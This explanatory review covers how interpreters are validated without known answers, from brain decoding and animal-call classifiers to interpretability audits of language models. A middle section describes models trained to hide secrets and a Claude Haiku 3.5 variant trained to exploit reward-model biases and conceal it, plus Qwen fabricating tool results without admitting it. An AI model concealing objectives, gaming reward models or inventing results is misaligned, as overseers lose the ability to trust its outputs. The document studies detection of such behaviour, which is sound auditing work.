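The first factor measures how well the picture explains the scan, and p(s) is the prior, or how common pictures of that kind are. The weaker the signal, the more the prior matters. Suppose that a person is thinking of an unusual scene, a piano on a beach, and that the prior favours an empty beach by 100 to 1. If the person is looking at the scene, the scan might favour the piano by 1,000 to 1, and the decoder will choose the piano by 10 to 1. If the person is only imagining it, the scan might favour the piano by just 10 to 1. The decoder will then choose the empty beach by the same margin, although the scan itself pointed to the right answer. (These numbers are invented.)

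The function g may also be wrong for imagery. According to Zhang and colleagues, the brain's representations of seen and imagined pictures overlap strongly for the subject of the picture but only weakly for its detailed layout. A decoder trained on seen pictures should therefore recover the subject of an imagined picture more reliably than its layout, even if the person imagines both clearly.

Results on seen pictures are a poor guide even to which decoder to use for imagined ones. Zhang and colleagues compared five decoders and found that they were less accurate on imagined pictures and also ranked differently. They regard the change in ranking as a warning sign, not a controlled result, because they took the figures from published work. Reese Kneeland and colleagues reported a consistent finding in 2025, when they introduced a dataset called NSD-Imagery. Simple linear decoders carried over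 to imagery better than complex ones, which tended to fit the particulars of the visual training data too closely.

Zhang and colleagues identify the error from scoring against a stand-in as a systematic bias rather than random noise, so more data would not remove it. Suppose someone memorised a photograph of a street with a red car, but now recalls the street without the car. If decoders are scored against the photograph, one that reads the memory faithfully will score lower than one that adds a car because streets usually have cars. Averaging over a thousand trials would make this wrong ranking more certain.

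The researchers could ask the person whether the car was there, but that would again rely on a report, which the patients of most interest cannot give. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method that the studies they reviewed had not used. An experimenter can describe a picture by combining simple parts, such as a blue square above a red circle, and have a computer draw it from the same rule. This gives researchers a picture to score against that the participant never sees. The method would test real generation, but only of scenes simple enough to specify completely, and only if people imagine what they are told to.

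### Patients who cannot respond

With unresponsive patients, researchers have usually tested whether the patient can follow an instruction, rather than what the patient is picturing. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident, meaning that she had periods of wakefulness but showed no sign of awareness. The researchers told her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. These tasks activate different brain regions in healthy volunteers, and her scans showed the same two patterns.

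Critics replied that the word "tennis" might trigger such brain activity automatically, without any decision to cooperate. Owen's team pointed out that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told the patient to rest. An automatic reaction to a word would normally fade much sooner, so the automatic explanation is unlikely, though this comparison relies on knowing how long such reactions last in an injured brain.

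Questions with known answers provide a stronger test. Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues (2010) scanned 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness and found five who could produce the patterns on request. They then told one of the five to use one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no", and asked him questions whose answers his family could verify, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. The scans showed the correct answer to five of the six questions and no clear answer to the other.

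Guessing would produce five correct answers out of five one time in 32, or about 3%. The result is therefore good evidence that the patient understood the questions, but it leaves the accuracy of later answers uncertain. If the method were right only 55% of the time for this patient, it would still get all five right about one time in 20. The team had also tested 16 healthy volunteers with three questions each and decoded all 48 answers correctly, which by the same reasoning suggests a success rate of at least 94%. This longer record is less directly relevant to the patient because the volunteers' brains were uninjured.

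Testing an interpreter on the same person it will be used on greatly reduces the worry about differences between groups. In 2012, Owen's team reported asking Scott Routley, a Canadian man who had spent 12 years with a diagnosis of vegetative state, whether he was in pain. His scans indicated that he was not, an answer no relative could have supplied. Questions with known answers support trust in his reply, but only to the extent that a patient who can confirm a name can also understand and judge a question about pain.

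A negative result on these tests establishes little. In the largest study of this kind, Yelena Bodien, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues (2024) combined data from six centres that had used fMRI, EEG or both. Of 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (about 25%) followed instructions covertly. Of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the brain test.

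Those 112 patients were known to be able to follow instructions, and the test missed 62% of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the test passes 5% of patients who cannot follow instructions. A patient who can follow instructions is then about 0.65 times as likely to fail (0.62/0.95) as one who cannot. A doctor who began at even odds should still put the chance that the patient can follow instructions at about 39% after a failed test.

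Correcting the 25% figure in the same way assumes that the two groups are alike, and there is good reason to doubt that. Patients who visibly respond may have milder injuries, or may fail the test for reasons that are less common among unresponsive patients. If the test missed 62% of capable patients in both groups and never passed anyone wrongly, about 65% of the unresponsive patients would be able to follow instructions. That figure could be far too high or too low, and no data from the responsive group can show which.

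A patient can fail these tests for many reasons besides a lack of awareness. The patient may be deaf, asleep, sedated or in pain, may no longer understand speech, or may be unable to concentrate for 30 seconds at a time. Movement in the scanner can also spoil the recording. Even among healthy volunteers, a 2011 EEG study by Damian Cruse and colleagues did not detect command-following in 3 of 12.

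Positive results also need checking. In the same study, Cruse and colleagues reported covert command-following in 3 of 16 vegetative patients. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and argued that the statistical method was unsuitable for the patients' data, and that the evidence for awareness therefore did not hold up. Testing the method on volunteers had not revealed this problem, because patients' EEG contains artefacts that are much less common in healthy people.

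### Pleasant and unpleasant calls

An animal cannot imagine something on request, so researchers who study emotion in calls must use the circumstances of a call to identify the emotion. Lefèvre and colleagues did this for their classifier of hoofed animals' calls. They used only contact calls, which animals make to keep in touch with one another, so differences between pleasant and unpleasant calls could not come simply from comparing, say, greetings with alarms.

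| | Classifier answered "pleasant" | Classifier answered "unpleasant" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pleasant | 126 | 42 |
| Labelled unpleasant | 53 | 683 |

The classifier recognised 75% of the pleasant calls and 92.8% of the unpleasant ones. A farmer would want to know how often an answer of "unpleasant" is right. In this test it was right 94% of the time, but 81% of the test calls were unpleasant. If the recognition rates stayed the same, 79% of "unpleasant" answers would be right in a herd where half of the calls were unpleasant, and only 16% would be right in a herd where one call in 20 was unpleasant.

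That problem arises even if calls work in exactly the same way in the new herd. Differences between species raise the harder question of whether the same sound means the same thing. Lefèvre and colleagues found that pleasant calls tended to be shorter, with a steadier pitch and less energy at high frequencies. They also trained a separate classifier for each species:

| Species | Accuracy |
|---|---|
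| Pigs | 99.91% |
| Przewalski's horses | 97.78% |
| Cows | 92.93% |
| Goats | 90.74% |
| Sheep | 88.55% |
| Wild boars | 82.71% |
| Horses | 81.38% |

Four of the acoustic measurements, including duration, mattered for all seven species, which supports the idea that related animals express emotion in partly similar ways. But accuracy may not carry over between related animals, since it differed by 17 percentage points between pigs and wild boars, which belong to the same species group. Each classifier was also trained on the species it judged, so the results don't show how well one would work on an unfamiliar species. Training a classifier on six species and scoring it on the seventh would test that most closely.

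The results were less encouraging when the researchers compressed the measurements to two dimensions and applied a basic classifier. It still scored 94.84% on pigs, but only 48% or 49% on goats, sheep, wild boars and Przewalski's horses. The team acknowledges that the compression may have discarded useful information. Still, the pleasant and unpleasant calls of those four species do not fall into two obvious groups, and the more powerful algorithm had to learn the distinction from the labels.

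### Labels that people infer from context

Everything in those tables depends on the labels being right. People chose the labels by judging the context, and the classifier learns to reproduce their judgements. If people had wrongly decided that a certain feeding situation was pleasant for goats, the classifier would score best by making the same mistake. Its accuracy on new calls would still look excellent, because the same people would have labelled those calls.

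Rats provide a case in which scientists have got further from human judgement. Rats make short calls at around 50 kilohertz and longer ones at around 22 kilohertz, both too high for people to hear. Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, summarise several kinds of evidence that the higher calls generally go with pleasant states and the lower ones with unpleasant states:

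- Rats tend to approach the source of the higher calls, except for some flat ones, and to avoid the source of the lower calls.
- Amphetamine injected into a reward area of the brain produces the higher calls, and drugs that block dopamine reduce them.
- Electrical stimulation of reward areas produces the higher calls, whereas stimulation of areas involved in fear and defence mainly produces the lower ones.

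A mistake about what rats enjoy would not easily explain all of these findings, because drugs and electrodes act on the brain without anyone having to judge whether the rats enjoy a situation. But male rats also make the lower calls after ejaculation, and some calls during play mix the two types. So even well-supported labels hold for call types on average, not for every call.

Labels of this quality let researchers test how well people judge an animal's emotions by ear. Maier and colleagues shifted rat calls into the human hearing range and asked people who were told nothing about the sounds to choose one of four emotions. In the first experiment, all ten listeners matched the lower calls to an unpleasant emotion and the higher calls to a pleasant one. In the second, 19 new listeners heard calls from a rat being tickled and calls that other researchers had recorded when they presented cat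 urine, each at three pitches. Listeners had an estimated 89% chance of answering correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

People were worse at judging arousal. Both recordings in the second experiment came from situations that should excite a rat, but listeners chose the more intense emotions only about 43% of the time, which was no better than chance. Their success at telling whether a rat was frightened or happy was therefore no reason to trust their judgments of how strongly it felt.

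The main weakness is the small number of recordings. Each experiment used one clip of each call type, so the 19 listeners provide good evidence about people but very little about rat calls in general. The clips also differed in rhythm. In the second experiment, one contained 30 short calls and the other four long ones, and listeners may simply associate quick bursts of sound with happiness. Everyone heard the medium pitch first, where every answer was correct, so the lower scores at other pitches might partly reflect the order. The result gives some support to human judgements of emotion in unfamiliar animals, but it does not justify using those judgements to label a large training set.

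A label for a call's meaning must also account for the animals that hear it. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* points out that watching when an animal calls provides evidence about the caller but not about what other animals understand. A crow might give the same call in two situations that researchers consider different, or other crows might treat two calls as interchangeable. Julie Elie and her colleagues addressed this problem in zebra finches by testing the birds' own categories. According to Frédéric Theunissen, a Berkeley neuroscientist whom Sanders quotes, this was the first time anyone had tested whether animals agree with human experts that different calls have different meanings. Because the birds agreed, a finch classifier's labels are more credible than labels based on context alone, although the names of the categories still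 come from people.

### Toddlers as a test of sound analysis

"The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI" (Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues, *Current Biology*, 2026), a Tel Aviv study, used toddlers' calls to test whether a popular method fails where people can check it. Many projects collect thousands of animal calls, use software to group the ones that sound alike, and treat the groups as a first draft of a vocabulary. Nobody can say whether a group of bat calls has a single meaning to bats, but adults can serve as the reference for toddlers' calls because adults are their intended listeners.

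*VoxSpace*, a code repository from the laboratory of Yoav Ram, one of the study's authors, sets out an analysis of this kind. It appears to belong to the study, although it lists three networks and four contexts, while press reports mention two networks and three contexts. The code uses networks trained on speech or animal sounds to convert each recording into a list of 768 numbers. It then uses two scores to measure how well the lists separate the toddlers' calls by category.

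One is the silhouette score. For each recording, let a be its average distance from the others in its own category and b its average distance from those in the nearest other category. The score is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

This score runs from −1 to 1. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, for example, the score is 0.2, so the categories are only slightly separated. A negative score means the recording is closer to another category than to its own. The other score comes from a simple classifier, which sets one recording aside, finds its closest neighbours among the rest, and checks whether most of them share its category.

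*VoxSpace* runs the same analysis on adult speech. This is a useful positive control, because a poor score on toddlers would mean little if the method could not separate adult words either. The researchers predicted that adult speech would separate better at deeper layers of the networks, while toddlers' calls would improve little or not at all. Two of the toddler categories are labelled ABA and IMA, the Hebrew words for "dad" and "mum", which shows that calls to a parent can sound quite different but serve much the same purpose.

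The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study uses babies to find why AI fails to truly understand* reports that the networks grouped some calls wrongly and that none of them arranged a sequence of a toddler's calls by urgency as human listeners did. The listeners heard the urgency grow, apparently from subtle changes in the sound. The information must therefore have been at least partly in the sound, and the networks had either discarded it or given it too little weight in judging which calls were alike.

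This is a fair criticism of grouping calls by similarity, but it applies less to classifiers such as the one for hoofed animals. The networks in *VoxSpace* received no further training on toddlers. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to give weight to the small differences that matter, if someone could supply the labels.

Reliable labels are probably harder to get for bats and whales than for toddlers. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) argues that people who judge the context of an animal's call will always be biased by their own umwelt, the world as their species perceives it. Adults share most of a toddler's umwelt and have usually spent years learning what children want, so they can interpret a toddler in a way that no person can interpret a bat. Hayadan reports that Taub and colleagues therefore recommend combining sound analysis with behavioural observations,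 playback of calls to other animals, and sometimes neural recordings.

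## Tests on models with a planted secret

People who label a goat's call have to infer the goat's feelings from the circumstances. Researchers who study a language model can instead train a secret into the model and check whether an interpreter finds it. The secret is a planted ground truth, a fact that researchers put into a subject so that they know the right answer.

Researchers can make 20 copies of a model that differ in a single lesson, keep the original without that lesson for comparison, and test each copy thousands of times, and they routinely do so. They call the altered copies model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists breed for experiments. A trainer can also teach a rat that a tone means food, but nobody can do all of this with a rat.

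### Secret words

The simplest secret to plant is a word. In a version of the game Taboo, researchers train a model to give hints about a word such as "moon" without writing it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this game to study when an activation oracle's answer can be trusted. They tested each of four oracles on 20 versions of a model, each with a different hidden word. They sent each version 100 messages and, for each message, asked the oracle about the hidden word in three wordings. This gave 6,000 samples per oracle for each confidence measure.

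The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the message but none of the text, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading the message. Without the activations, its input would have been the same for all 20 words, and it could not have been right more than once in 20.

Torrielli and colleagues first let the oracle write its answer freely. They then tried a forced choice, taking whichever of the 20 words the oracle assigned the highest probability. They also scored how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

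| Model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Separation, confidence the oracle wrote | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

When the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

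Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle chose the right word in the forced choice, so it had information that its written answer left out.

An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates. The best substitute that Torrielli and colleagues found was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that agreed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time overall. Among the 19.4% of cases in which at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time.

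Agreement is less useful when an oracle favors one answer regardless of the question. The same researchers found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions. In a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one such oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced a separation score of 0.83, so the activations had influenced the oracle without changing its answer.

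In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simply rephrasing a question also moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle explained the answer with an invented story about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that a question gives an oracle something to build a made-up explanation on, whereas an NLA receives no question.

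### What a hit on "book" is worth

NLAs tend to produce certain words whatever the model's secret is. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models with a planted secret word, using prompts unrelated to the secret, and gave the difference to an NLA. They sampled four descriptions of each difference and counted a word as found if it appeared in any of them. With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" was found in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word.

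Suppose that the NLA always mentions "book" when "book" is the secret. Because it also mentions "book" 40% of the time when the secret is something else, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. Among 20 models with different secrets, the NLA would mention "book" for the "book" model and, on average, for 7.6 of the other 19, so only about 12% of hits would be correct. Testing only the "book" model would not reveal these false hits, because the NLA would score perfectly on it.

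The false hits are partly due to the counting rule, which accepts a hit from any of four descriptions and is therefore a form of selection. If the four were independent, each would mention "book" about 12% of the time, since 1 − 0.88⁴ is 0.40. The ratio for a single description could then be as high as 8. The word itself may also contribute, because NLAs often begin by naming the kind of text they detect, and "book" and "song", the two words that caused most of the false hits, are both kinds of text.

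Most other words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret. The team also trained the Qwen NLA further on six of the secret-word models and tested it on seven others. It named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, while most wrong words appeared in less than 2%. A ratio of 18 between those two rates would raise the probability that a word is the secret from one in 20 to about even. But the extra training also introduced a new error, in which "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of descriptions of a model with a different secret. The only way to discover such errors is to run the NLA on models with other secrets, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend.

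### Oracles that learn to overlook a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will audit can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of those versions.

In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse, and every oracle did worse on these models.

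The information still reached the oracle, since a probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the right answer. The blind spot was specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" missed "leaf" but not "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it left a trace throughout the training data but never helped to answer a training question.

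An oracle that finds nothing in the model it trained on may therefore have learned to ignore what an auditor is looking for. An interpreter trained on the original model is a useful second check. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that existing NLAs mostly still worked on lightly retrained models, although they performed noticeably worse on the largest, Llama-3.3-70B.

### A model with a hidden objective

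Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective, following a design from earlier research. The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training, by exploiting their supposed mistakes.

Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

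The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it lacked information about the earlier research. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the model, search its training data, and use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It had to identify the root cause of the model's behaviour and list as many of the resulting oddities as it could.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. An earlier grader had given too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so the team added a rubric clause crediting it. Two researchers marked 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader's marks matched theirs, and left it fixed. The clause is reasonable, but it probably helps NLAs more than sparse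 autoencoders, because an NLA can produce the required conclusion as a sentence.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA. Without one, they found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

How much the NLA helped depended on which training data agents could search. When they could search all of the data, the NLA still raised their success rate. When they could search only the first-stage data, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing. Agents with all of the data did worse than those with only the first-stage data, because they tended to search the later training data first. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an oddity, such as chocolate in an omelette, with the idea of reward-model bias. It did not significantly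 increase the number of oddities they found.

The NLA's success may also have come from its verbalizer's weights. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. A description that mentions the Oxford study might come from those weights instead of the activation. Li and colleagues had seen verbalizers make this substitution with facts about invented people.

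Whether the NLA drew on the activations or on the copy's memory hardly matters for showing that the model knew about the biases, which is all the rubric tested, because the copy's memory is good evidence of what the original model learned. But that memory is not evidence that the model was using the knowledge when it wrote a recipe. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although they presumably started with the same memory, which suggests that the activations contributed. A more direct control would be to feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the NLA and count how often it still mentioned reward-model bias.

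### Injected concepts

Researchers can also plant a concept for a moment, without any training, by steering. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this to test whether models can report on their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method. Lindsey recorded a model's activation when the prompt was "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The result is a vector v that represents the word. Lindsey then added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought:

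new activation = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the injection. Models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, did so about 20% of the time at the most effective setting.

A correct answer does not always show that the model detected anything. Injecting the vector for "cat" also makes a model talk about cats, so it may write the word only because the vector is still active. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses this by injecting the concept earlier in the conversation and removing the vector before the model writes anything. The models could still detect that an injection had taken place.

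In the open models studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), largely separate mechanisms detected an injection and identified the injected concept. The models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and sorted the models' claims of detection by whether they named the right concept, the wrong one, or none in particular. It concluded that this kind of introspection does not depend on the content, which implies that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. A model's claim that a concept was injected therefore deserves more weight than its claim about which concept it was.

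A model's silence is weak evidence in either case. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that suppressing the activation patterns behind refusals raised detection by 53% without meaningfully increasing false alarms. The models could detect many injections they had not reported.

Training improves these reports. The best of seven models in *Steering Awareness* (2025) learned to detect 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean inputs. This skill carried over to vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. The models had learned to recognise a particular kind of disturbance, which may not resemble a thought that arises during ordinary processing.

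Injection can also test interpreters. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their basic NLA, trained on layer 24, named the concept more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. An interpreter can therefore miss a concept because it reads the wrong layer.

### Whether planted secrets resemble natural states

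Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, secret words, or a habit of giving bad advice. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject left traces that helped auditing agents identify that subject.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found such traces. Their NLA recovered secret words most often from tokens that come before the user's message, when nobody had asked the model anything. A suspicion that a conversation is a test should appear only after something in the conversation prompts it. An interpreter that relies on a permanent trace could therefore score well on secret words and still miss the suspicion.

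Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model either on sample conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of interpretability tests depend strongly on this choice and other details of the training. Mixing in unrelated training data makes a planted behaviour harder to detect, which suggests that some published successes partly reflect how researchers made the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a model organism's activations are and training such models to meet several criteria at once.

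In other ways, planted secrets are harder to find than natural states. Researchers train these models to conceal the secret, whereas a model may not tend to hide an ordinary belief.

Some secrets are harder to put into words than others. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three models trained on dangerous advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave more widely. An AI agent used each interpreter's output to try to work out what the training had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that compares activations without a trained verbalizer. Simply questioning the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions were full of remarks about format and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. A motive is more like these broad tendencies than like a secret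 word, so success at finding secret words is weak evidence of how often an NLA would identify a motive.

### Known states that nobody planted

Bazzani and Mossing built tests around states that arise without special training but still have a checkable answer. All of them used Qwen3-8B.

The first test covers latent knowledge, which a model has but does not report when asked. The team chose texts whose author's age group, historical period or native language was known. They asked Qwen for these facts in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations while reading the text. Qwen was more accurate from the descriptions with almost every wording, so the NLA revealed information that Qwen's own answers did not. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a capable auditor might have little need for the NLA.

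The second test concerns why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong answer in the last. If Qwen chose the marked wrong answer, the team removed the square and asked again. The square had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. An AI judge read the NLA's description of the activation at the final square and estimated whether the square had influenced Qwen's answer.

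This test is closer than the secret-word test to questions about motives, because its answer concerns what caused the model's behaviour. NLAs also improved least on it. Scores stopped rising after the first 100 rounds of the NLA's main training, and none of the team's improvements to the method helped much.

The third test looks for fabrication. The team gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They then used a judge to check whether the NLA's descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication, so a flag is good evidence of fabrication, although someone reading the transcript might also notice that the tool had failed. Results varied so much between training runs that the team did not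 use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

Fabrication also left a different pattern from a secret word. The NLA named secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, so averaging activations over a longer passage diluted the signal. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging over it made them easier to detect. A reading method tuned on secret words would therefore be a poor choice for detecting fabrication.

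Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later fell even though the NLA kept getting better at its training task of rebuilding activations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why further training may not help:

- The activations may not contain the information. This could explain the flat scores on hint influence and author age. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that NLAs did not help to predict the effect of editing a prompt.
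- The activations may contain it, but describing it may do little to help rebuild them. Descriptions of historical period, and of the methods Qwen used to solve mathematics problems, became less informative with longer training, perhaps because details that were more useful for rebuilding crowded them out.
- Training may reward the information, but the NLA may still be learning to express it. Scores on secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the training.

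The planted tests use secret words and injected concepts. A developer who decided when to stop training based only on those scores could end up with an NLA that is better at finding planted secrets but worse at describing how the model solved a problem.

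## Checks by shuffling and by reconstruction

Researchers cannot plant a secret in a sperm whale or ask it what its clicks meant. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose a check that needs neither a known correct translation nor the animal's cooperation. All three helped develop the theory of unsupervised translation with Goldwasser, which covered when translation should be possible but not how to tell whether a particular translator works.

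The paper prints a passage in Santali, a language of eastern India, beside three fluent English versions: one about a religious text, one about a railway line in Patna, and one about wild animals. A reader who does not know Santali cannot tell from their fluency which one is a translation and which are invented.

### The shuffle test

Researchers first divide a recorded exchange into turns by which animal is calling. The translator processes each turn without access to the others. A judge, which can be a language model, then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that reads more naturally.

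If the translator invents each turn, the true order should be no more coherent than a shuffled one, and the judge should pick it about half the time. When the turns carry the meaning of a real conversation, replies follow questions, so shuffling makes the text less coherent. The translator has to work turn by turn because a language model given the whole exchange could write a coherent dialogue about anything.

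Suppose the exchange has k turns. They can appear in k! orders, of which one is true. Let ρ(T, T′) be 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled text T′ to the true order T, and 0 otherwise. Then:

shuffle score = 1 − [ sum of ρ(T, T′) over all shuffled orders ] / (k! − 1)

An invented conversation has three turns: (1) "Where is the squid?", (2) "Below the ledge", and (3) "I looked there and found none". There are five shuffled orders. If the judge rejects four of them but prefers 3, 1, 2 to the original, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The translation may still be perfect, because 3, 1, 2 also makes sense as a conversation.

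A single exchange is weak evidence, because a judge that ranked the six possible orders at random would put the true one first or second a third of the time, and so give a score of at least 0.8. Researchers therefore need the average over many exchanges. With six turns there are 719 shuffled orders, so Paradise and colleagues sampled ten at random. They showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping which text came first, because some models tend to pick the text in a particular position. They excluded one small model whose choices depended almost entirely on position.

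### Tests on human and invented languages

Since nobody has correct translations of whale calls, the team tested the method on human-language texts that have English versions. They chose ten languages with little text online and took ten Wikipedia articles in each. Fifteen language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of every article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 also judged the order of the paragraphs. On untranslated English articles, it had picked the original order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. For a reference score, GPT-4 rated each translation against the English article.

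The second experiment used ten languages that GPT-5 had designed to be unlike human ones. The imaginary speakers of Sidiku, for example, split into as many as 64 stone shards that share one mind, and they form sentences from simultaneous tremors. The translators worked one sentence at a time, using a long description of the language and its speakers.

Across individual Wikipedia articles, the shuffle score and the reference score had a correlation of 0.54. The correlation was much higher when the team averaged the scores for each translator or each language.

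| Correlation with the reference score | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Across translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Across languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the shuffle score accounts for about 29% of the variation in the reference score, too little to approve or reject a single translation. The noise comes partly from using only ten shuffles and partly from English articles that are not direct translations of the originals. Averaging removes some of it, so the test is better suited to comparing translators than to checking one output.

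Even the figure of 0.96 calls for some caution. The translators spanned several generations of OpenAI's models, and newer models do better at most language tasks, so many other tests would probably rank them in a similar order. In the second experiment, GPT-5 invented the languages, translated from them and judged the results. The translators also started with a detailed grammar, which no whale translator will have.

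The experiments showed why a fluency rating is not enough. When models translated whole articles at once, a judge with no reference rated GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5 and gave at least 90 out of 100 to more than 94% of each model's translations. Many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations then scored very low when compared with the English article.

### Good translators that fail and bad ones that pass

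Some exchanges have no order to detect. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows that repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", with a single "I'm hungry" in the middle. Shuffling barely changes this conversation, so a perfect translator would score about 0.5. They contrast the cows with an imaginary young whale who proposes a dive and argues with its mother about how many breaths they have taken since the last one. If real calls are more like the cows', researchers can't learn anything about the translator from a score of 0.5.

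A bad translator can also pass. If each turn began with its number in the sequence, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. The authors reply that anyone reading the output would notice. A less obvious cue could be harder to catch. Suppose goats call more loudly as an encounter goes on, and a translator detects only loudness. It could render quiet calls as grumbling and loud ones as threats, producing a convincing quarrel in the right order even if the goats were calling for a lost kid.

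A consistent mistranslation also passes this test. A translator that always wrote "dolphin" for "shark" would keep most of the links between one turn and the next. A score reliably above 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the translations depend on the calls and preserve something that changes during the exchange, but it does not show that the words are right or help to choose between "leopard" and "climb".

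The judge is also biased towards the order that people would find natural, but animals might call simultaneously or follow rules of conversation that look random to us. The invented languages do not test this well, because GPT-5 could find the original order of their English versions 94% of the time. The texts were still organised in a way that a model trained on human writing could follow, however strange the grammar was.

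The paper also offers a mathematical argument that observation may be enough in the early stages of translation, without experiments on the animals. Suppose n experiments would identify the best translator in a family, and each experiment reveals b bits of information about which one it is. Let ε be the cost of one observation as a fraction of the cost of one experiment, and suppose the observers spend only 1/c of the experimenters' budget. With at least 99% probability:

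extra loss from relying on observation ≤ √( εc × (3b/2 + 10/n) )

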